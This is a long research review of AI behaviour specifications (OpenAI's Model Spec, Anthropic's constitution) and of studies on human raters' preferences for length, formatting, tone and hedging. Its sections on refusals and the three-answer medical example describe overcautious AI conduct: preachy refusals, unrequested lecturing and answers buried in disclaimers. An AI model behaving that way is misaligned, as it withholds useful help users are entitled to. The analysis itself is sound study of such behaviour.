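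#### Refusals and moralizing

OpenAI asks that refusals never be preachy. Its examples are more informative than the rule, because the accepted and rejected versions often refuse the same thing.

| Request | What OpenAI accepts | What OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A graphic sex scene | A plain statement that the model can't write explicit sexual content, with an offer of a milder scene | A refusal to "engage with content like that" |
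| Racist jokes | A refusal to insult people based on race, with an offer of other jokes | A reminder to treat everyone with kindness |
| Whether using fentanyl twice a week is bad | The risk of overdose and where to find support | An apology and a refusal, "in good conscience", to endorse it |
| Content that makes a competitor look bad | An offer to highlight the strengths of the user's own product | A refusal to spread false information, which the user hadn't asked for |

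In the fentanyl example, both versions warn the user about overdose. The rejected version is worse because it treats the question as a request for approval. The racist jokes example is less clear-cut. The accepted refusal also gives a moral reason, but it describes what the model will not write, while the rejected version tells the user how to behave. A rater could learn this distinction from the examples but would struggle to infer it from the word "preachy".

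Avoiding a lecture can also mean leaving out a fact. In the 2024 draft's ideal reply, the assistant told a user who insisted that the Earth was flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. In the 2025 version, it instead said that scientific consensus disagrees but that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. The newer reply is just as short and no more preachy, but it corrects the user.

Some corrections are not worth making. If a user calls Massachusetts a favourite state, OpenAI considers it condescending to point out that Massachusetts is officially a commonwealth. A rater taught only that good answers correct mistakes in the prompt might reward that correction. Under the limit in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, the answer should also leave the word "state" uncorrected, because doing so misleads nobody.

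#### Warmth

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, describes the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. By October the advice was more specific. The assistant should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and be friendly and frank without being saccharine or using "therapy speak". For a user who dreads Monday, OpenAI accepts a reply that suggests planning something small to look forward to, and rejects a livelier one with an epic breakfast, a coffee emoji and an assurance that the user has "totally got this".

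The assistant should be warm only as far as honesty allows. If a user admits to cheating on a partner and asks whether the partner will forgive them, the assistant may sympathize but may not promise that the partner will. The Spec also gives these rules different levels of authority. Context alone can override the advice to be warm, but only an explicit instruction can override the rules against lying and flattery.

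Raters usually have no such hierarchy. They give one overall verdict, even when one answer is kinder but less true than the other. A rater who has never met the user can easily see that a reassurance is kind but can't know whether it is false.

### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's constitution

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, which ask the model to be faithful to people's intentions, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. The update also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains the update as a whole by saying that models are becoming more capable and taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's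 intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

This is a reasonable argument for having fewer style rules. A model that can generalize from the reasons people dislike boilerplate shouldn't need a list of phrases to avoid, and a list can't cover every case. But a year earlier, OpenAI itself had written that working out such defaults from general principles on the fly was impractical and made the model's behaviour less predictable. This may now be practical with more capable models, but predictability still matters to a business that wants every customer to get the same kind of reply.

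Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of what OpenAI removed was not about style. "Love humanity" and "be curious" used to be whole sections, and Mowshowitz would have given them more weight. The objection has some merit, since the old section on loving humanity covered the assistant's values as well as its manner. Under the new value of care, the model should still attend to the circumstances of the people its work affects and follow social norms, so OpenAI did not drop the subject entirely.

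Cutting the style guidance is more likely to weaken the advice against excessive hedging than the advice to express uncertainty. In the 2025 version, the advice against hedging was in the chapter on style, while the advice to express uncertainty was in the chapter on honesty. Honesty is now one of the five values, and it includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A model with good judgement could still avoid needless caveats, but it would have to recognize them without a list.

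The new wording may take time to affect ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, notes that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods so that they internalize its principles. A change in the assistant's tone in November 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about the new wording.

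In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which is written mainly for the models and used in training. It treats needless caveats and unrequested lecturing as faults of excessive caution, so adding another warning isn't automatically the safe choice. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. But deciding which caveats are "needless" takes as much judgement as deciding which are "excessive", the word OpenAI uses.

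### One medical question with three answers

The first draft of OpenAI's Spec includes an example in which a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The flat answer below is OpenAI's example of a bad reply, and the calibrated one is shortened from its ideal reply. The third is an invented answer with the faults that OpenAI later warned against.

- Flat: You have orthostatic hypotension.
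- Calibrated: This is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure when you stand up. Common causes include dehydration and some medicines. Standing up slowly may prevent it. See a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.
- Buried in disclaimers: I'm sorry you're going through this. As an AI, I can't give medical advice, and every body is different. Dizziness is a complex symptom with many possible causes, one of which may be low blood pressure, but this is not a diagnosis. Please consult a qualified professional about any health concern.

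A rater whose guideline says only "avoid hedging" will probably choose the flat answer, which has no "typically", "may" or "if". That answer could well be right, since it names the usual cause. But it is a diagnosis based on one sentence from a stranger, and a user with a heart problem might take it as a reason not to see a doctor.

If a guideline's only rule on hedging is "express uncertainty", raters will mark down an answer that expresses no doubt, but they have no reason to prefer a calibrated answer to one buried in disclaimers. They may even prefer the buried answer, because it expresses more doubt. Adding a rule against excessive hedging doesn't solve the problem, because raters still have to decide which doubts are useful and which are excessive.

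The two longer answers differ on OpenAI's later test, which is whether the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. The cause matters because a dehydrated person can drink some water, while someone on a new medicine should ask about it. The severity matters even more because it determines whether the user should see a doctor. Saying that every body is different gives the user nothing to act on. The reminder about being an AI might reduce a user's trust in the answer, but ChatGPT already displays a general notice to check important facts.

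The words "or should" leave a loophole, because a cautious developer could argue that advice to see a doctor should always influence the user and so belongs in every medical answer. The calibrated answer avoids this problem by making the advice conditional, which helps the user decide whether this dizziness needs a doctor. The buried answer recommends a professional for any health concern.

For such topics, the 2024 draft calls for concise disclaimers that make the assistant's limits clear and recommend a professional where appropriate. This rule would also lead raters to the calibrated answer. But the full version of OpenAI's ideal reply opens with "Dizziness can have many possible causes", which is close to the generic hedging the company discouraged a year later.

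Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters would rank the flat answer last because medicine is a high-stakes area and the answer overstates what anyone could know. The other two are both truthful, so raters would choose between them on helpfulness and again prefer the calibrated answer. HelpSteer3-Preference raters would skip the question because it asks for medical advice.

Applying any of these rules takes some medical knowledge, which raters may not have. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes guidelines for raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Google told them to grade some answers using their current knowledge or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. In one training example, raters had to judge the doses Bard recommended for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

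Lisinopril can cause dizziness on standing, so for a user who takes it, the mention of medicines may be the most important detail in the calibrated answer. A rater who doesn't know about this side effect could easily mistake that mention for one more caveat. A guideline could help by telling raters to keep a warning if it identifies when the user should act differently, and to mark it down if it would fit equally well in an answer about a sore knee. This would catch the boilerplate in the buried answer, but raters would still need some medical knowledge to notice when an important warning was missing.

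## Raters' style preferences in existing comparison data

Researchers have published large collections of preference comparisons, so anyone can check how often the longer or more heavily formatted answer won. Many of the choices come from people who had little or no guidance on style, and these give a rough idea of what people prefer without instruction. Others come from projects whose guidelines covered length. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the projects differ in many other ways.

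### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters judge answers to their own questions, without rater training or a style guideline. The research group LMSYS started the site, which later became LMArena and then Arena.

Raters in existing comparison data tend to prefer longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 votes on answers from more than 70 models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of rejected ones, so when only one of the two answers had an exclamation mark, that answer won at least 54% of the time. Voters also favoured bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, but not emojis or links.

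These averages don't separate an answer's style from the ability of the model that wrote it. If the most accurate models also write the longest answers, long answers will win even if voters don't care about length.

Style control is a statistical adjustment for this problem. An ordinary Arena ranking gives each model a strength score and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict votes from the difference between two scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the formula, for differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages:

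P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is the weight on that difference. A regression estimates the β and γ values together from the votes.

LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. For length, this gives

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

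A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (|z| = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (|z| = 0.02). LMSYS then normalizes these values so that the coefficients are comparable.

| Style feature | All four features controlled, 2024 | Only markdown controlled, 2024 | Tone and emojis also controlled, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
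| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a typical difference in length between answers from equally strong models raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. With a typical difference in the number of lists, the one with more lists has a less than 51% chance.

The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Long answers contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes part of the effect of length to lists. Adding markdown to the regression barely changes the length coefficient, which goes from 0.267 to 0.249.

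A small coefficient can still change the ranking of a model with an unusual style. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place in the overall ranking and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling only for length moved Claude 3 Opus to 14th, and controlling only for markdown moved it to 8th, presumably because its answers had less formatting than its rivals'.

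When the site published new estimates in April 2025, the length coefficient had barely changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects for models that search the web. The text ranking still had a style-controlled version in 2026, when the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that its public data lacked a recent model. A maintainer then updated the data.

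Arena has since used the same method for influences other than style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had switched the user to a comparison partway through. Arena found that in these votes the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each. Arena doesn't explain the same-company advantage. Users may have got used to a certain style, or they may have stayed with a company whose models they liked.

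### What if longer answers are better?

Longer answers are often better, so a preference for them may not be bias. Style control answers one version of this objection, that the length coefficient of 0.249 comes only from strong models writing more. The regression gives every model its own strength score, so it doesn't attribute a model's general ability to the length of its answers. It estimates the length coefficient largely from variation within the same match-up, such as whether model A does better against model B when A's answer is longer than usual for that pairing.

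But a model's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate. The regression doesn't include each answer's accuracy, so it would attribute any resulting wins to length.

Style control can remove credit for substance along with style. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One model adds 60 words on testing the cleaner on a hidden corner first, and another adds 60 words on the history of carpets. Style control treats both additions the same. If voters reward the useful warning, the length coefficient goes up, and the adjusted ranking takes away some of the credit the first model earned by being helpful.

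The method also assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect for every prompt and every voter. Someone who wants a packing list and someone who wants a yes or no may have opposite preferences about length, and the coefficient averages over both. A coefficient of zero could mean that nobody cares about length or that voters who prefer long answers balance those who prefer short ones.

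Style control is good evidence that length predicts votes even after accounting for which models wrote the responses. It can't show how much of that association is length bias. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

### Enthusiasm and emojis

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the mood of the user's messages. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

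Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. These raw win rates don't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. In the regression that controls for both, the coefficients for tone (0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative) are much smaller than the coefficient for length (0.238).

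Some of the apparent appeal of enthusiasm comes from the length and layout of enthusiastic answers. When LMArena left those features out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042. The coefficient for emojis was slightly below zero in both regressions. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no human preference for emojis.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer a chatbot that complies. That is plausible, and would mean the preference is partly for following instructions.

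The site's examples show how hard it is to separate tone from content. In its example of a very negative answer, the user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The answer says this never happened and calls the question nonsense. It is rude, but it also corrects a false premise, which many rater guidelines call for. The example of a negative answer tells the user that a detail in a riddle was unnecessary and then gets the riddle wrong. Someone could vote against that answer because of its tone, its arithmetic or both.

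### Different raters, different preferences

Chatbot Arena's voters are not typical of people who supply preference comparisons. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and a language model described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

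The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Correctness may decide most of those comparisons, and their method can't detect it well. The results therefore cover the more subjective conversations, where style can matter more.

Raters consistently preferred structured formatting across the datasets. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning. In the Community Alignment dataset, where raters chose among four answers from one model, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a 48-point lower chance of winning.

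The 19 points and LMSYS's tiny coefficients for markdown are not directly comparable, because Movva and colleagues contrasted answers with and without a whole style of formatting, while LMSYS split formatting into three counts and estimated the effect of a typical difference in each. Movva and colleagues also didn't adjust for which model wrote each answer, so if strong models use more markdown, some of the 19 points reflect the models' strength. Layout's true effect on a voter's choice is probably smaller than 19 points, but LMSYS's separate coefficients may make it look more trivial than it is.

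In Community Alignment, raters disagreed about lists more than about any other feature the researchers measured. On average they strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, education and gender. A reward model that learned only the average would serve the raters who preferred paragraphs badly.

Raters sometimes have good reasons to prefer lists. One rater in Community Alignment chose a bike tour plan because the list made the route easier to follow.

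Preferences on tone reversed between datasets. Chatbot Arena raters strongly preferred an informal tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, but it was the most disliked feature in PRISM, whose raters were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Reddit users, who rate comments by upvoting them, favored flippant jokes, while raters in Anthropic's data disfavored them. People may well want jokes from strangers on a forum but not from an assistant they have asked for advice.

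The preferences a dataset can reveal also depend on how its answers were written. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied a lot in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment prompted one model to write answers with different values, so they varied more in topic and less in style. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, raters' choices contain no information about politeness, whatever guidance raters received on it.

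### Length and uncertainty in Anthropic's data

The raters who produced HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, largely decided for themselves what counted as helpful. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) plots their choices against the relative difference in length between answers and reports that they favoured longer ones. Saito and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so this preference may not have been a mistake.

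These raters also disliked uncertainty. With length held constant, an answer's chance of winning was 14 points lower if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points higher if it gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that raters in preference data tend to reject answers that express uncertainty. Movva and colleagues see their result as support for Zhou's finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

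But "uncertainty" in this analysis covers several kinds of answer. Descriptions of closely related features mention confusion, reluctance and a failure to give any substantive information. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure what you mean" as a reply to a clear question is judging helpfulness. Rejecting "this is typically caused by low blood pressure" in favour of an unqualified diagnosis would be more worrying, but the 14-point figure doesn't show how often raters did that.

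Other datasets suggest that people accept uncertainty when it fits the question:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
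| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

PRISM's raters disliked both one-sided opinions and refusals to engage, which is reasonable on a subject like abortion. In Community Alignment, one rater compared answers about the language skills needed for a job, preferred the one that distinguished between everyday and senior roles, and called another "too strict". That distinction made the answer longer but also more accurate.

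Chatbot Arena voters disliked refusals more than anything else, and refusing was associated with a 31-point lower chance of winning. In the clearest cases, Movva and colleagues found that one assistant had correctly refused a toxic request while the other model complied. The voters were the users who had made the requests, so their choices can't show whether a professional rater would have objected to the refusal's wording.

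All these figures are associations, and the researchers say they can't be sure that the features caused the choices. On Chatbot Arena, simple features captured 93% of the improvement over guessing achieved by a reward model trained on the same data, but they captured only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The features therefore missed most of what a reward model could predict about the Anthropic raters' choices.

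### Summaries with a conciseness rule

In its 2020 summarization study, OpenAI gave raters written guidance that included conciseness as a criterion but ranked it below essence and accuracy. The trained models' summaries were longer than the human-written reference summaries of the same Reddit posts, so OpenAI adjusted the results for length.

Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of OpenAI's models against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. Raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of that model's original lead over 50%.

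Raters may still have followed the rule on conciseness. A summary with a few more words can cover another important point from the post, and choosing it for that reason would follow the instructions. The study had no group of raters who worked without the rule, so the 5 points might have been more or fewer without it.

### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The link between raters' scores for helpfulness and verbosity nearly disappeared in the second.

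| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with character count | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Average answer, in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Average prompt, in characters | 2,492 | 713 |
| Raters per answer | 1 | At least 3 |
| Raters in the project | About 200 | About 1,000 |

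Wang and colleagues take the lower correlations to mean that verbosity influenced raters less when they judged helpfulness. The correlations are weak evidence that better instructions reduced that influence, because the HelpSteer2 guidelines came mostly from HelpSteer and almost everything else about the project changed.

The relationship between verbosity and helpfulness was weaker in HelpSteer2. Verbosity scores also varied less, which can lower a correlation by itself, but that explains only part of the drop. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness divided by that of verbosity gives the average difference in helpfulness for each extra point of verbosity. This fell from 0.27 to 0.10 points on the five-level scale. For every 500 extra characters, the difference in helpfulness fell from 0.22 to 0.05 points, even though answer length varied more in HelpSteer2.

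One likely reason raters rewarded length less in HelpSteer2 is that its answers were already longer. An answer of 500 characters, or about 80 words, may well leave out something the user needs. At 1,500 characters, another paragraph is less likely to add anything important. The same raters, following the same instructions, could therefore reward extra length in the first dataset and be indifferent to it in the second.

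The tasks changed too. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks, such as summarizing or answering questions about a supplied document, while most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer's answers all came from one 43-billion-parameter model, while HelpSteer2's came from three generations of NVIDIA models, another company's model and some human writers. With stronger models, nearly all the answers were coherent, and helpfulness depended even more on correctness. Since correctness in these guidelines includes completeness, the correctness score may reflect some of the value of a longer answer.

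HelpSteer2 also used a different scoring procedure. Raters scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which made it easier to give each an appropriate score. The project kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped prompts where raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. In all, the final dataset excludes about half of the ratings. If some raters liked long answers and others disliked them, this filtering would have removed some of the evidence of that disagreement.

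Combining several raters' scores also reduces random error, which normally strengthens correlations. This may have contributed to the higher correlation with correctness, but it can't explain why the correlation with verbosity fell. The change in the answers and the filtering therefore remain more likely explanations than noise.

#### Agreement on verbosity

Agreement on verbosity within HelpSteer2 is also encouraging, as it rose from 0.34 to 0.54 after edge cases were clarified and quality control became stricter. But the edge cases that Wang and colleagues mention aren't about verbosity. They include whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Agreement also rose on the other four scales, including complexity, where it went from 0.29 to 0.42. Keeping only the three closest ratings out of up to five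 would raise agreement even without any clarification.

Higher agreement on verbosity also means only that raters gave more similar scores for an answer's length relative to its prompt. They could all agree that an answer is verbose and prefer it for that reason.

### Length in raters' written reasons

HelpSteer3-Preference asked raters to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Its guidelines said that verbosity should normally have no direct impact on the choice, yet 31% of the justifications contained a word that Wang and colleagues associate with length. This figure may overstate how often raters ignored the guideline, because the list of words includes not only "short", "concise" and "verbose" but also "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive", which can describe content rather than length.

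A rater can mention length or detail and still follow the guidelines. If one answer about renewing a passport leaves out the photograph, a rater might prefer the other because it is more detailed, and the guidelines count missing information against correctness. Another rater might choose the shorter of two equally good answers because it is more concise, as the tie-break requires. A third might mention that the better answer is longer but worth the extra reading. A rater breaks the rule only by letting length outweigh a real difference in quality, and counting words such as "detailed" or "concise" in raters' explanations can't identify those cases.

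The count can also miss breaches. The researchers took their keywords from the 500 most common words in justifications and describe the method as precise but likely to overlook many cases. A rater who complains of "rambling" isn't counted. "Repetitive", "unnecessary", "bulleted" and "numbered" all count towards coherence, so an unknown number of the 49.5% of justifications with a coherence word are about padding or layout.

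Raters' stated reasons are an imperfect guide to their choices. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment against the features their method found in the same pairs. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The explanations clearly contain some information about raters' preferences, but a rater may also prefer the longer answer at a glance and then write that it is more informative.

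An earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a higher share of justifications with a length word, at 46.5%. The lower share in the later dataset isn't evidence of progress, because its justifications averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier one, and a shorter text is less likely to contain any given word.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, words about length appeared in 38% of justifications for code, 33.5% for science and mathematics and 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figure for code to an extra instruction that told code raters to check for comments, which may well have prompted them to write about detail. But these raters were software engineers, who might have cared about comments without being asked.

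How strongly raters state a preference may also depend on the agency that manages them. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their choices clustered around "better". Translated managed the multilingual raters, who chose "slightly better" more often, although they worked from largely the same guidelines. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

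## Experiments that change what human raters see or are told

A search of preprints on preference data, crowdsourcing and human evaluation found no experiment that randomly assigned raters to different guidelines for judging the same pairs of assistant answers. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere or inside a company.

Comparing published studies is a poor substitute for these experiments. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers in which people judged longer machine-written texts and found that only about half included the guidelines. Developers' technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for choices such as how to word rater instructions, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

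Several experiments come close. Some change the question or the information that raters get, while others keep the instructions fixed and change the text.

### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different wordings, but the people compared paths on a map rather than texts. Participants first learned a delivery game in which, for example, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between short paths in answer to one of three questions:

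- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about outcomes should lead people to add up the points each path earns, while the question about decision-making should lead them to judge how close each path comes to the best possible play. These standards can give different answers because a vehicle may pick up a coin by driving away from its destination.

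With nine people per question, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards adding up points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Participants in the control groups already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions, which left less room for change.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. Choices didn't shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards judging decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

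Training people worked better than rewording the question. Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two measures, practised with feedback and then compared paths. Both groups' choices moved clearly towards the measure they had learned. When other groups trained on one game and then judged another, only the easier measure, adding up points, carried over. People who had learned the harder measure reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect fatigue. A rater who has to apply five ranked criteria to two long answers probably has similar trouble.

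Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions, the game's equivalent of a reward model, on people's choices. In the original game, rewording the questions led to near-optimal play more often. Training people to add up points clearly changed their choices but gave comparatively poor results in the same game, so an instruction can change raters' choices as intended and still produce a worse reward model.

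The results are only suggestive for assistant answers. Participants knew the rules for scoring a path, but there are no such rules for scoring an answer about tax. The statistical tests also compared individual choices rather than people, so a few unusual participants in a group of nine could have strongly influenced the results.

### Telling raters about the user

In another experiment, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used real assistant answers and changed what raters knew about the user. They point out in *Contextualized Evaluations* that the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. They randomly showed raters either a question alone or the question with up to ten details, such as the user's expertise or budget. In a third condition, the models had also seen the details before answering. They collected 2,700 human ratings across the three conditions.

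With these details, the share of written reasons that cited surface features, such as length, tone, formatting and clarity, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points for both human and AI raters. Agreement among human raters rose by about 3 to 5 points when only the raters had the details.

The effect on human verdicts varied between pairs of models. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o in 49% of comparisons when raters saw only the question and in 51% when they also saw the details. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, ties rose from 4% to 18%, and Claude's share of wins fell from 59% to 46%. With at most 100 questions per pair, some of this could be noise.

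The experiment also changed two things at once. Raters who saw the details had to check whether each answer satisfied them before giving an overall preference, and that step alone could have drawn the raters' attention away from style. A group that saw the details without having to check the answers against them would have separated the two effects. Still, telling raters who is asking looks like a promising alternative to a fixed rule on length.

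### Padding and confident wording

The best evidence that padding by itself raises people's ratings comes from an experiment on scientific reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings and summaries and copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

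Padding raised the average score by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen rating of the padded version is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

Padding still raised scores when raters scored criteria separately, by 0.25 points for understanding and 0.83 for coverage on five-point scales. Someone skimming a review could easily mistake a copied abstract for thorough coverage.

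Each participant saw only one version, but a rater comparing two answers can see that one is much longer. Repeated headings might stand out more side by side, or the longer text might look like more work. The trial had no group with a rule against rewarding length, so it measures only the habit that such a rule is meant to correct.

Confident wording can affect even judgements about facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset.

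| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers acknowledge that their count isn't strictly unbiased, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain that reversal. Crowdworkers flagged about as many factual errors in simple language as in complex language, so not every change of style misled them.

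The crowdworkers were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Many may have understood the instruction but not had time to follow it.

Raters also had trouble judging each criterion separately, which the instructions asked them to do. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to the wrong prompt, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

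#### Adding a checklist

The same study includes a comparison that is close to a test of guidelines. One group checked answers for ten kinds of error and also gave an overall score. Another group gave only an overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. The checklist group's overall scores were more strongly correlated with the recorded errors, which the researchers interpret as priming.

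That correlation is weak evidence, because in the checklist group the same people recorded the errors and gave the scores, so a rater who disliked an answer could have both recorded more errors and scored it lower. Comparing the two groups' average scores avoids this problem. Without the checklist, the model Falcon 40B came first with 3.79 out of 5, just ahead of MPT 30B with 3.76. With it, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. MPT had fewer errors of almost every kind, including repetition, irrelevant material and broken formatting requirements, so one would expect this change if a checklist draws attention to faults. But the differences are small, and participants apparently chose which task to sign up for rather than being assigned at random.

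### Experts and separate scores

Expert raters are less likely than crowdworkers to let length outweigh factual accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 everyday questions at lengths of about 50 and 100 words, some with deliberate mistakes. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Both groups had the same instructions. The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a higher number means more wins.

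| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The Elo formula converts a gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins, counting a tie as half. The long answer with major errors would get about 58% against the short correct one among crowdworkers, and about 31% among experts. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

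When both answers were correct, however, experts and crowdworkers favoured the longer one about equally, by roughly two to one. Expertise seems to have helped raters judge factual accuracy without reducing their preference for length, although the longer answer may often have been better. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so the estimate of their preference is less precise.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers still gave short correct answers almost the same accuracy rating (963) as short answers with several major errors (955). A separate accuracy scale doesn't help raters who haven't checked the facts. Experts were better at finding errors, but when judging helpfulness they preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did.

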